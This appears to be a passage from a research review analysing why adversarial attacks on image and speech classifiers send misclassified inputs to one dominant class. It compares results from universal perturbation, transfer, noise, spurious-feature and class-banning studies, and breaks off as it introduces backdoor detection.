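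They then replaced those final layers with new ones, trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes while the earlier layers stayed fixed, and added the perturbation they had made for the ImageNet version to the photographs. The ImageNet network had labelled the perturbation "common iguana". The new network labelled 99.99% of the perturbed photographs "frog". The perturbation apparently gives nearly all images the same last-layer features, and the final layers determine which class those features are assigned to. Examining only the last layer's weights and offsets would therefore miss where most of the concentration happens.

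### Changing the attack and its images

If dominance depended only on the network, the same class should dominate under every attack. The two studies allow a partial check, because both used pretrained networks from the Torchvision software library and limited pixel changes to 10. *Dominant Patterns* also built its perturbations from three sets of images: ImageNet photographs, COCO photographs, and artificial images of only four classes. The table gives the dominant class and its share of the predictions.

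| Network | *FG-UAP*, ImageNet | *Dominant Patterns*, ImageNet | *Dominant Patterns*, COCO | *Dominant Patterns*, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | brain coral, 93% | sock, 84% | church, 85% | brain coral, 86% |
| VGG19 | brain coral, 93% | common iguana, 93% | common iguana, 88% | spider monkey, 55% |
| ResNet152 | theater curtain, 86% | theater curtain, 84% | theater curtain, 84% | vestment, 62% |
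| DenseNet121 | not tested | carton, 78% | theater curtain, 74% | borzoi, 28% |

ResNet152 had the same dominant class under both attacks, and changing from ImageNet to COCO made no difference. VGG19 is harder to reconcile with the idea of one naturally dominant class, because one attack sent 93% of the images to "brain coral" and the other sent 93% to "common iguana". VGG16 had three different dominant classes in four tests.

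These networks seem to have several classes that are almost equally easy to reach. If one class's advantage over another is as slight as the 10% longer weight vector in the three-class model, a change in the objective or in the images could easily change which class absorbs the most images. Targeted attacks give this some support. Ye and colleagues aimed their *FG-UAP* attack at ten randomly chosen classes on VGG16, and 73% to 84% of the images reached the target, depending on the class. When they aimed it at "brain coral", 94% did. With another method, DF-UAP, 91% of the images reached "brain coral", compared with 24% to 82% for the ten random classes. "Brain coral" was therefore easier to reach than the random classes with both methods, but with *FG-UAP* the others weren't far behind. "Sock" and "church" were not among the targets.

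Repeating an attack can also produce different perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images into five different orders, they got five perturbations for GoogLeNet that pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. They don't report whether the five had the same dominant labels, and the angles can't show this because two perpendicular perturbations can move images into the same class. Ye, Qin and colleagues repeated each of their attacks several times and found that the class images moved into was stable.

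All of these repetitions used one set of trained weights. None of the studies retrained the same network from a new random start and compared the dominant classes, so a class could be dominant because of the photographs, the network's design or chance in a single training run.

### Medical images

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found dominant classes in tasks with far fewer labels. They adapted seven network designs from ImageNet to skin photographs (seven classes), retinal scans (four) and chest X-rays (two). They built the perturbations with the fast gradient sign method instead of DeepFool. This method shifts pixels in the direction that most increases the loss on the current label and, like DeepFool, needs no target class.

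The dominant class varied with the network and the type of limit on the perturbation's size. On Inception V3, most skin images moved into the class for actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease or into dermatofibroma, while VGG16 labelled most of them benign keratosis. Most retinal scans went to choroidal neovascularization on Inception V3 and to diabetic macular edema on ResNet50. When the limit applied to the largest pixel change instead of the perturbation's overall length, Inception V3 spread the skin images over four classes, and VGG16 switched from labelling most X-rays pneumonia to labelling most of them normal. Hirano and colleagues compare one network of each design, so chance differences in training could explain some of the variation between designs.

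The skin results may not contradict the frequency theory, in which common classes are easier to reach. The two classes that received most of the errors on Inception V3 had only 229 and 76 of the 7,000 training images, while ordinary moles had 4,689, but Hirano and colleagues evened out the classes during training by showing the rare images more often. The attack can also change more labels by sending images to a rare class, because images already in the destination class keep their label. Sending everything to "mole" could change only about a third of the labels, compared with nearly all of them for a rare class. A preference for rare destinations may therefore come from the attack's goal and have little to do with the classifier.

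With two equally common classes, the fooling rate cannot exceed 50% if all images end up in one class. VGG16 and VGG19 stayed at about that level on the X-rays. Inception V3 reached 81.7%, which is possible only if the perturbation moved many images from normal to pneumonia and many others from pneumonia to normal. Neither class was dominant. A linear classifier could not produce this result, because a single perturbation would favour the same class on every input.

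### Training data and newer models

*Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) compares ResNet50 networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, on a version that keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures, or on both. Training on shapes gave little protection. With pixel changes limited to 10, universal perturbations had fooling rates of 88% to 92.5% on the networks they were made for. They were less effective on other networks, and one made for the ordinary network changed 48.3% of the labels on the network trained only on altered textures. Co and colleagues conclude that the different training had changed which features the network was vulnerable to.

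The paper doesn't report which classes its untargeted perturbations favoured, but it does report results for a targeted perturbation for each of the 1,000 classes on three of the networks. Success rates ran from about 30% to 80%, with most between 50% and 70%, so under the same limit some classes were reached more than twice as often as others. The training data also affected the rates for individual classes. The perturbation for "police van" made the ordinary network classify 54.6% of the images as police vans, compared with 68.1% for the network trained on altered textures and 41.1% for the one trained on both. The networks all had the same design, so it can't explain these differences.

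How perturbation size affects which class images are assigned to is largely unknown. Co and colleagues varied the limit on pixel changes from 2 to 12 but reported only fooling rates, and Hirano and colleagues showed confusion matrices for only one size per type of image. Few counts have been published for vision transformers other than the three DeiT networks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report which classes receive the errors under universal perturbations for newer transformers or for vision-language models, which classify a picture by matching it to written labels.

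## Where errors go under individual attacks, image corruption and ordinary use

A universal perturbation must work on thousands of images at once, but an attack that computes a new perturbation for each image can push that image towards its nearest class. For most photographs, that is probably a class that looks similar. In the earlier example, the picture's score for "cat" leads "dog" by 0.3 and "ship" by 5.1. In a linear model, "ship" could be the nearer class only if it gained on "cat" more than 17 times as fast as "dog" did, so a twofold difference in class sensitivity would not change which class is nearest.

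Dominance should therefore be weaker when images don't share a perturbation. It could still appear when several competing classes are about equally close, or when the perturbation removes most of the image's content.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) counted the classes that networks assigned to individually attacked images. They used AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, and kept only the 19,025 validation photographs that all seven networks classified correctly. They used one network to compute a perturbation that pushed a photograph into a target class, then gave the perturbed photograph to the other networks. A second network often misclassifies the photograph too, but rarely as the target class. Its label therefore depends more on the photograph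 and the second network than on the attacker's choice of target.

The perturbations came from two methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image in many small steps that lower the loss for the target class, and after each step it reduces any pixel change that exceeds a set limit. The limit here was 38 on a scale of 0 to 255, almost four times the limit of 10 in most of the universal attacks. The other method, named CW after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small perturbation that raises the target class's score above every other class's score by a set amount. Together, the two methods produced 289,244 examples that misled a second network, about 15 per photograph.

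In 71.1% of these cases, the new label was one of the five classes ranked highest for the unperturbed photograph. The correct class takes one of the five places, so four wrong classes out of 999 received 71.1% of the errors, and the top two of those four received 59.6%. An even spread would have given the four classes 0.4%. (The paper also gives a count of 215,717 examples, which would be 74.6%, but its separate figures for PGD and CW, 71.5% and 70.5%, agree with 71.1%.)

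Ozbulak and colleagues also checked how many errors stayed within the same branch of the ImageNet hierarchy, which groups the classes by meaning. Large branches inflate this count. A photograph of an organism can be misclassified as any of 409 other organism classes, so about 41% of errors would stay in the branch even if they were spread evenly over all the wrong classes. The last two columns below show this baseline alongside the published rates.

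| Branch | Classes | Errors that stayed in the branch | Expected from an even spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 1.7 |
| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 2.2 |
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 |
| Device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 |
| Garment | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% | 10 |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 |
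| Arachnoid | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% | 65 |

Errors stay within the "organism" branch at the highest rate, but relative to branch size, the tendency to stay is far stronger among spiders and cats. Branches of similar size also differ widely. Misclassified images of dogs and their relatives were mostly labeled as other canines, while two thirds of the errors on devices went to classes outside that branch. This is probably because the classes under "device" or "mechanism" are grouped more by function than by appearance.

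No single class could have dominated the errors on both artifacts and organisms. Since 89.3% of the errors on artifacts stayed among artifacts, an organism class could receive at most 10.7% of them, and an artifact class could receive at most 10% of the errors on organisms. Ozbulak and colleagues don't report how many errors went to each class, so one dog breed might have absorbed many of the errors on other breeds. That seems unlikely to explain most of the canine errors, since 75.7% of them went to one of the photograph's four runner-up classes.

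### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues tabulated how often their one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 could turn each class into each other class. The tables are almost symmetric. Cats turned into dogs much more easily than into automobiles, but for most pairs the attack succeeded about equally often in both directions. In a symmetric table, each class gains about as many images as it loses, whereas a dominant class gains many and loses few. One would expect symmetry if the images of two similar classes all lie close to the boundary between them.

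"Ship" was an exception to the pattern on Network in Network, one of the three networks. Ships were fairly easy to move into other classes, but it was hard to get other images classified as ships, so "ship" was roughly the reverse of a dominant class. On another network, the exception was "deer". Since the exceptions differed between networks trained for the same task, the photographs alone can't explain them.

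Su and colleagues suggest that the region for "ship" may be long and thin, though they didn't measure it. Ship images would then lie close to a boundary, while few images outside the region would be close enough to be pushed into it. In a linear model, either class's score can gain on the other's at the same rate, so an asymmetry between them would have to come from the margins rather than from a difference in sensitivity.

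Su and colleagues built their first tables from a version of the test set that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise altered pictures, and they attacked even pictures the networks already misclassified. They later repeated the attack on original test pictures the networks classified correctly. The tables were again nearly symmetric, including those for an attack with no target class, but ships became airplanes much more often than airplanes became ships. This asymmetry rests on few cases. With 300 pictures and nine targets each, the networks' success rates of 3.56%, 4.93% and 6.00% amount to 96, 133 and 162 successes, an average of between one and two for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes.

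### Classes that receive errors on CIFAR-10

"Cat" on CIFAR-10 comes closer to dominance under individual attacks. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024) studied six adversarially trained networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-169, PreActResNet-18, WideResNet-70-16 and DINOv2. They computed each class's false positive score, the share of all errors that the class receives. "Bird" scored 80% on this measure in the example of classifier B. With ten classes, the average score is always 10%.

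On unaltered pictures, "airplane" and "cat" had the highest scores. "Bird", "deer" and "dog" had the lowest accuracy, but relatively few pictures of other classes were misclassified as one of these. Medi and colleagues then tested 17 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. "Cat" still received the largest share of the errors, although that share varied with the corruption.

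Medi and colleagues also attacked the pictures with PGD, computing a separate perturbation for each one and limiting pixel changes to 8. In the confusion matrix, averaged over the networks, "deer" had the fewest correct classifications and "cat" was the most common wrong answer. Their targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with a limit of 2, also succeeded more often with "cat" as the target than with "deer". They had already reported the same experiments in a 2023 workshop paper, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

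Each picture had its own perturbation, so one class can receive a large share of the errors without a shared perturbation. The same directions may still lead from many of the pictures into "cat", but Medi and colleagues didn't test this. Without measuring the region classified as "cat", they conjecture that cats vary so much in appearance that the region has a complicated shape, with boundaries close to pictures of almost every class.

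Resemblance between classes could also explain part of the result. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so a class that looks somewhat like the other five can receive many misclassified images even if none are trucks or ships. Medi and colleagues write that a significant portion of the other classes moved into "cat", but they show the matrix only as a colour chart and don't separate animals from vehicles. In Zhi and colleagues' matrix, errors were most common among animals, which suggests that resemblance matters.

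The studies disagree about whether "cat" is itself easy to attack. Medi and colleagues don't list it among the weak classes, whereas *GF-Score* ranked it weakest in most of its CIFAR-10 classifiers. Different networks and measures may explain this. For instance, Medi and colleagues' formula for class-wise accuracy also counts pictures of other classes that are not assigned to the class. Their result for "deer" under PGD, which doesn't depend on the formula, shows that the class that loses the most pictures need not be the one that receives the most.

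A failed attack doesn't prove that a class is far away, because a better attack might have reached it. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can produce a given label. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, applied it to three networks that classify handwritten digits. They took 200 pictures of the digit 9 and excluded those that a network misclassified. For each remaining picture and each digit from 0 to 8, they searched for the largest pixel change at which the network would provably never output that digit.

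The sizes differed significantly between most pairs of target digits, so some wrong answers are closer to a 9 than others. The sizes for a given target also differed significantly between networks, much as the exceptions to symmetry did in the one-pixel tables. Bosman and colleagues ran this test only on 9s, so their results can identify attractor classes for "9" but can't show whether any digit is dominant.

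### Noise and blur

Noise and blur can cause a network to put most images in one class, even though they aren't optimized to cause errors. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet with people on twelve kinds of image manipulation. The people and networks chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, bottle and truck, each with the same number of images.

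Geirhos and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely the answers were spread, as *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had done. If q_j is the share of answers that name category j, the entropy is the sum of −q_j·log₂ q_j over all categories. It is 4 bits if all 16 categories are equally common, 2 bits if the answers are divided evenly among four categories, and zero if every answer is the same.

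People's answers stayed roughly evenly spread across the categories as the pictures got worse, while all three networks increasingly favoured certain categories. Which categories they favoured depended on the type of noise. Under strong uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every picture. Under phase noise, which randomly displaces the wave patterns that make up a picture, it mostly answered "dog" or "bird". Geirhos and colleagues found that class frequency didn't fully explain these preferences.

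The scoring may have favoured categories that contain many classes. The networks sort pictures into 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the classes within each category. "Dog" covers more than a hundred breeds, so a network that spread its probability evenly across the classes would answer "dog". This could contribute to the result for phase noise, but it can't explain the "bottle" result.

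Each picture received its own random noise, so the pictures shared a grainy texture but not an identical perturbation. At the strongest setting, Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast to 30% and then shifted pixels by up to 90% of the full range, which left very little of the original picture. ResNet-152 was then mostly classifying the noise, much as the networks under universal attack gave perturbed images the label of the perturbation alone.

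Training on distorted pictures can remove the preference for one class. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) also found that networks trained only on clean pictures tended to predict a single class at high levels of noise or blur. After further training on distorted pictures, a network's confusion matrix was more like people's. But the benefit may not extend to other distortions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and its accuracy on uniform noise was no better than guessing. A class may therefore dominate under noise more because of how the network treats unfamiliar textures than because of the class itself.

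### Ordinary errors and unequal training sets

When images are unaltered, classifiers seem to mistake them for classes they resemble. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) compares the confusion matrices of five networks with those of people. The three strongest networks had very similar matrices, which were also close to the human one. If these networks had strongly favoured a class for reasons unrelated to appearance, their matrices should have differed more from the human one.

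Recent studies rarely include full confusion tables. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) charts false negatives and false positives by class for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The charts show how many images each class loses to other classes and how many it receives from them, but not which classes those are.

When one class is more common in the training data, a classifier can misassign many inputs to it. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) examines networks that decide whether a face has a given attribute. For wavy hair, where the training pictures were split 68% to 32%, the error rate was about ten times lower for the more common answer. For oval faces, pointy noses and big lips, with splits of about 75% to 25%, the network did worse than guessing on the rarer answer, misclassifying more than half of those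 pictures as the common one. A network trained to compensate for the imbalance had more even error rates, and none was worse than chance.

When there are more than two classes, the accuracy for one class does not show which other classes its misclassified images were assigned to. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) compares networks trained on balanced and unbalanced collections of wildlife pictures. One unbalanced collection had only 2% as many pictures of warthogs as of impalas. Training on unbalanced data raised the accuracy for six species, including impala, zebra and elephant, and lowered it for six others, including warthog, camel and buffalo.

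This agrees with the theory that decision boundaries shift from common classes towards rare ones. But the accuracies don't show whether the network labelled the misclassified warthogs as impalas, elephants or another rare species. A camera-trap network could also have several common classes that each absorb the rare species most similar to them, with no single dominant class.

### Objects associated with a class

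A class can also absorb pictures because they contain an object that often appears with members of that class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call such an object a harmful spurious feature if it alone makes the network predict the class. One example is the bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Several networks label pictures of feeders "hummingbird" even when they contain no hummingbird.

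To find these objects, Neuhaus and colleagues split each class score into parts:

1. They took the last-layer features of the class's training pictures and multiplied each feature by its weight for that class.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which these products vary among the pictures. The class score then equals a constant plus one contribution from each component.
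3. Starting from a plain grey image, they changed the pixels to make a component's contribution as large as possible, which shows what the component responds to.
4. Two people looked at the results, together with the training pictures that had the largest contributions, and marked components that responded to something other than the class.

They used an adversarially trained ResNet50 because step 3 would produce meaningless noise on an ordinary network. The search found 322 such features in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

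Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained an object associated with a class but not the class itself. Four networks, three of them not adversarially trained, labelled photographs of graffiti as freight cars and photographs of eucalyptus as koalas. The networks could make this error even when another class was present, labelling bees on a feeder as hummingbirds. Ordinary testing can miss such errors if the test set contains few feeders without hummingbirds.

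Other features are found in two classes but are more common in one. Jets of water appear in training pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often with fireboats, and the networks labelled many fountains with water jets "fireboat". The effect depends on how often the feature appears within each class, so it can occur even if both classes have the same number of training pictures.

For a larger test, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how well a network could tell these photographs from real pictures of the class, using the probability that a random real picture gets a higher score for the class than a random picture with only the object. A perfect network would reach 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The ResNet50 used in the search averaged 0.630. Large networks trained only on the standard ImageNet classes reached 0.803 to 0.882,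 and those first trained on a version with many more classes reached 0.893 to 0.921. These figures exaggerate how often such objects cause errors in practice, because the test includes only photographs that at least two of four networks had already misclassified.

They also tested the cause by preventing the marked components from raising the class score. The ResNet50's average rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The associated object's contribution to the score therefore caused part of the confusion. This supports the idea that a class can absorb images because the network responds strongly to a feature it associates with that class, which can be a plainly visible object such as a bird feeder.

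A bird feeder can lead a classifier to predict "hummingbird" only in images that contain one, so "hummingbird" needn't be a dominant class overall. It might become one if someone added a feeder to every image. A universal perturbation may work similarly, by adding the same class-associated pattern to every image.

### Similar classes and common classes

The size of a perturbation doesn't determine whether misclassified images go to similar-looking classes or to one common class. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed PGD larger pixel changes than most universal attacks use, yet most of the errors went to runner-up classes. The two kinds of attack may differ partly because perturbations lose some of their effect when they transfer to another network.

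Where errors go seems to depend largely on whether the disturbance gives the images a common pattern. A universal perturbation or the texture of strong noise can outweigh the original content and give most images the same label. Perturbations computed separately for each image needn't share a pattern, and undisturbed images have no added pattern, so errors are more likely to go to each image's own runner-up class.

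The results for "cat" and for unequal training sets don't fit this division well. In both cases, one class absorbed errors from pictures that shared no added pattern, which suggests that the class has a lasting advantage in the network. That advantage could be a larger region, a more sensitive score or, for "cat", a resemblance to many other animals.

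## Experiments that forbid or promote a target class

If a network tends to assign misclassified inputs to one class, banning that class as a target should make universal perturbations less effective, and pushing inputs into it should be easier than pushing them into other classes. Vadillo and colleagues tested both predictions on speech. Comparable work on images has mostly tested the second.

### Banning the leading classes

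The speech network sorts short recordings into twelve classes: the commands "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go", plus "silence" and "unknown", which covers other words. It has only two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it labelled 85.52% of the test recordings correctly. Each recording is a list of 16,000 values. A fixed conversion turns these into a table of frequencies over time before the first layer. Vadillo and colleagues perturbed the 16,000 values directly, as an image attack perturbs pixels, and limited each perturbation's vector length to 0.1.

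They adapted the step-by-step method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, using 100 training recordings per class. Unlike the original, their version keeps a step only if it raises the share of training recordings that change label. In ten runs, "left" received the most errors six times, "unknown" three times and "up" once. The leading class received 78% to 94% of the errors in eight of the runs. In the other two, "left" and "unknown" together received nearly all the errors, with 59% and 38% in one run and 45% and 50% in the other.

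They then banned "left" for ten more runs, and both "left" and "unknown" for another ten. DeepFool could no longer target a banned class, and the method discarded any step that moved the current recording into it. Other recordings could still end up in that class.

| Banned classes | Class with the most errors, in ten runs | Mean fooling rate | Highest fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left 6, unknown 3, up 1 | 37.94% | 46.34% |
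| left | unknown 9, up 1 | 34.90% | 37.73% |
| left, unknown | up 7, right 2, go 1 | 33.75% | 37.49% |

The errors stayed concentrated under both bans. The leading class received at least 69% of them in all 20 restricted runs, while "left" never received more than 20%. Errors can therefore concentrate in one class without a particular class being available. The image results for VGG16 are similar, with "brain coral", "sock" and "church" each dominating under a different attack or set of images.

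Vadillo and colleagues compared the fooling rates with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results. At the 5% level, both bans lowered the rate significantly, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Vadillo and colleagues suggest that some classes are more dominant than others, though the bans lowered the rate by only three to four percentage points on average. If we match the runs by number, banning "left" gave a higher fooling rate in three of the ten pairs.

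A ban may also lower the fooling rate because DeepFool has to take a longer step towards another class whenever the banned class is the nearest one. This would happen even if the banned class had no advantage across the whole set of recordings. Banning a class that is often nearest but never dominant would show how much of the drop comes from the ban itself.

### Perturbations that the network recognises as one class

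During the unrestricted runs, Vadillo and colleagues tracked the fooling rate, the share of recordings assigned to the dominant class, and the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belongs to that class. Over the first pass through the training recordings, the average correlation was 0.79 between fooling rate and confidence, 0.87 between fooling rate and share, and 0.91 between share and confidence.

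High correlations are unsurprising here. The method discards every step that fails to raise the fooling rate, so the rate can only rise from zero, and any other quantity that grows during the search will correlate with it. A recording that moves into the dominant class also counts towards both the fooling rate and the share.

The next experiment is more informative because it reverses the procedure. Without using any recordings, Vadillo and colleagues started from very faint random noise and changed it in 100 steps to raise the network's confidence that the noise belonged to a chosen class, again with a length limit of 0.1. They ran 100 trials for each class, then added the resulting perturbations to the test recordings. The last column below gives the results of the earlier runs, excluding those in which the class was banned.

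| Chosen class | Mean fooling rate | Best of 100 trials | Changed labels that went to the chosen class | Earlier runs in which it received the most errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 32.57% | 37.25% | 96% | 6 of 10 |
| unknown | 30.31% | 33.88% | 95% | 12 of 20 |
| up | 25.53% | 28.19% | 93% | 9 of 30 |
| stop | 25.07% | 27.21% | 92% | 0 of 30 |
| no | 23.46% | 25.82% | 93% | 0 of 30 |
| right | 23.25% | 27.28% | 92% | 2 of 30 |
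| go | 22.99% | 25.66% | 92% | 1 of 30 |
| down | 22.56% | 24.68% | 87% | 0 of 30 |
| off | 21.56% | 24.46% | 92% | 0 of 30 |
| on | 19.50% | 22.43% | 88% | 0 of 30 |
| silence | 17.85% | 21.71% | 84% | 0 of 30 |
| yes | 16.91% | 20.40% | 83% | 0 of 30 |

The perturbations for "left" and "unknown" changed significantly more labels than those for the other classes. Those for "left" came within about five percentage points of the 37.94% that the universal attack reached using 1,200 recordings. For every chosen class, most recordings that changed label moved into that class.

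The results also depended on the original word. Perturbations for "no" changed the label of 72% of the "go" recordings but only 7% of the "stop" recordings, and perturbations for "go" changed 69% of the "no" recordings. "No" and "go" share a vowel, so their similar sound probably explains much of this. Perturbations for "left" had a broader effect, changing at least 40% of the recordings in seven of the eleven other classes, compared with two for "no". In the report's terms, "no" looks like an attractor for "go", and "left" looks like a candidate for dominance.

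### The sensitivity hypothesis

These results led Vadillo and colleagues to hypothesize that a class dominates because the network is more sensitive to that class's features. Features here are patterns in the data that the network associates with a class, whether or not a listener would notice them.

Vadillo and colleagues mention possible links to non-robust features and class-identity directions only in a footnote, and they didn't test either. Their preprint says that the results "could be related to" these ideas, and the journal version calls the results consistent with earlier explanations. Both versions leave the question of which patterns the network recognises as each class to future work. The researchers used random noise and singular vectors to test the other two explanations, region size and shared directions.

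The evidence for the hypothesis is partly circular. Vadillo and colleagues infer sensitivity from how many recordings a perturbation can move into a class, and identify dominance from where a universal perturbation with the same length limit moves recordings. If one class is the easiest to push recordings into, a method that keeps only the steps that raise the fooling rate will tend to push them there. In that case, attributing the dominance of "left" to the network's sensitivity to "left" adds little to the observation that recordings are easy to push into that class.

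The experiment still rules out the possibility that "left" and "unknown" dominated merely because of how the universal attack adds up its steps. The second method took no such steps and used no recordings, yet the same two classes came first. Their advantage therefore seems to come from the trained network, though it is still unclear why they have it.

Differences in offset, not just sensitivity, could also explain the fooling rates. In the three-class linear model with b_1 = 0.5, all three class scores are equally sensitive, and only the offset of class 1 differs. Suppose we repeat the experiment there, finding for each class the perturbation of length 0.9 that the model assigns to it with the highest probability. The perturbation for class 1 moves both other inputs into class 1, while those for classes 2 and 3 change no labels, so class 1 would have by far the highest fooling rate.

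A fooling rate combines the two causes. Separating them would require measuring how much a perturbation of fixed length, added to real inputs, raises each class score relative to the others, and comparing that rise with the inputs' original margins.

The order of the classes gives the hypothesis mixed support. The three classes with the highest fooling rates, "left", "unknown" and "up", also led most of the earlier runs, and "up" usually led once the first two were banned. But "stop" and "no", which never led a run, have higher fooling rates than "right" and "go", which led three runs between them. Three runs are too few to count heavily against the hypothesis, and the gaps in fooling rate are small. A search for the most effective perturbation may also depend more on the best trial than on the average one. In their best trials, "right" and "stop" are nearly equal, at 27.28% and 27.21%, while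 "go" is still lower.

The "unknown" class covers many different words, so it may absorb errors because it is a catch-all, and most image classifiers have no such class. The network correctly labelled only 66.42% of the "unknown" test recordings, the lowest figure of the twelve classes, so the class's dominance can't simply be a result of the network recognising it well.

### Images as noise beside the perturbation

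In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) ran an image, a perturbation and their sum through VGG19 and recorded all 1,000 class scores for each. They then measured the correlation between the sum's scores and those of the image and the perturbation separately. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

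The first check of the method used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the sum received the label of one of the two photographs, and the higher correlation identified which one in 96% of cases. In the other 555 pairs, the sum received a label that neither photograph had alone. The two correlations were closer together in those pairs, which suggests that neither photograph controlled the result.

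Zhang and colleagues then added different disturbances to a randomly chosen photograph:

- **Random noise.** With a typical pixel change of a tenth of the full range, the scores for the sum still had a correlation of 0.91 with the photograph's scores.
- **A universal perturbation targeted at "sea lion".** The scores followed the perturbation's, and their correlation with the photograph's was close to zero. No pixel changed by more than 4% of the full range.
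- **An untargeted universal perturbation.** The perturbation again had the higher correlation, but by less.
- **A perturbation computed for that photograph alone.** The photograph kept the higher correlation, although its label changed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains its own features and that images act like noise relative to it. A perturbation made for one photograph seems to work only in combination with that photograph. This agrees with the earlier finding that attacks made for individual images mostly move each image to the class the classifier had ranked second. The plots in the main paper use one photograph and one target class, with other cases in a supplement, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how often it occurs.

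If images are only noise to a universal perturbation, it shouldn't matter much which images an attacker uses to build one. Zhang and colleagues built targeted perturbations from photographs in ImageNet, COCO, VOC and Places365. On VGG16, these moved an average of 75.0%, 75.1%, 74.7% and 73.4% of ImageNet test images, respectively, into the target class. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background images need some of the variety of real photographs. The speech perturbations needed no background, and this difference may come from the kind of data or from the networks.

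Some target classes were easier to reach than others. The table gives the average share of images classified as the target, for perturbations built from ImageNet photographs. It also compares the standard deviation across eight target classes with that across five runs for "sea lion" alone.

| Network | Images that reached the target | Spread across eight targets | Spread across five runs for "sea lion" |
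|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.6% | 13.3 points | 1.2 points |
| GoogLeNet | 59.9% | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| VGG16 | 75.0% | 7.8 points | 0.7 points |
| VGG19 | 71.6% | 6.9 points | 2.5 points |
| ResNet152 | 66.3% | 7.0 points | 2.1 points |

Chance differences between runs are too small to explain the spread across targets. The spread is similar to the differences between spoken commands, and it is consistent with the wide range of success rates that Co and colleagues found across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But AlexNet, which had the widest spread of the five networks, had the least concentrated errors under *FG-UAP*. If large differences between classes were enough to produce a dominant class, AlexNet's errors would be expected to be the most concentrated, though eight targets are a small sample.

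The patterns are largely specific to each network. A "sea lion" perturbation made for VGG19 changed 83.4% of the labels on VGG16, which classified 44.5% of the images as "sea lion". On AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet152 it changed 35% to 54% of the labels, but these networks classified almost none of the images as "sea lion". If dominance depends on sensitivity to such patterns, that would help explain why the dominant class changes from one network to the next.

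Zhang and colleagues also made untargeted perturbations with an attack called TUAP, which encourages a dominant class to emerge. TUAP lowers the correct class's score and raises that of whichever wrong class is currently ahead, so a class with a small early lead on many images is raised further at every step. In the earlier comparison on VGG19, TUAP produced near-total concentration.

### Dominant patterns and confidence

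The attack in *Dominant Patterns* resembles the speech experiment more closely, because it also uses the network's response to the perturbation alone. But Vadillo and colleagues chose the class in advance, and Ye, Qin and colleagues did not.

Ye, Qin and colleagues report the network's confidence in its label for the perturbation alone, so we can check whether that confidence predicts how many images get the same label. In eleven of the twelve tests tabulated earlier, the confidence was above 93%, and the network gave the perturbation's label to between 55% and 93% of the test images. In the twelfth, DenseNet121 labeled a perturbation made from artificial images "borzoi" with only 58% confidence, and it gave that label to 28% of the test images.

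Perturbations classified with low confidence were thus weakly dominant, but those classified with high confidence weren't always strongly dominant. DenseNet121 classified one perturbation as "carton" and VGG19 classified another as "spider monkey", each with 94% confidence, yet the first moved 78% of the images into its class and the second only 55%. Confidence measures the network's response to the perturbation alone, while the share of images that move also depends on how strongly the network still responds to the pattern when it is combined with a photograph.

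### The smallest change needed for each class

These experiments fix the size of a perturbation and count the inputs it moves to another class. One can also fix the share of inputs and measure the smallest perturbation that moves that share into a given target class. Doing this for every target class would show which is easiest to reach, without relying on where an untargeted attack sends inputs.

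Security researchers already use such a procedure to find backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and labelling them all as one class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how a detector called Neural Cleanse looks for one:

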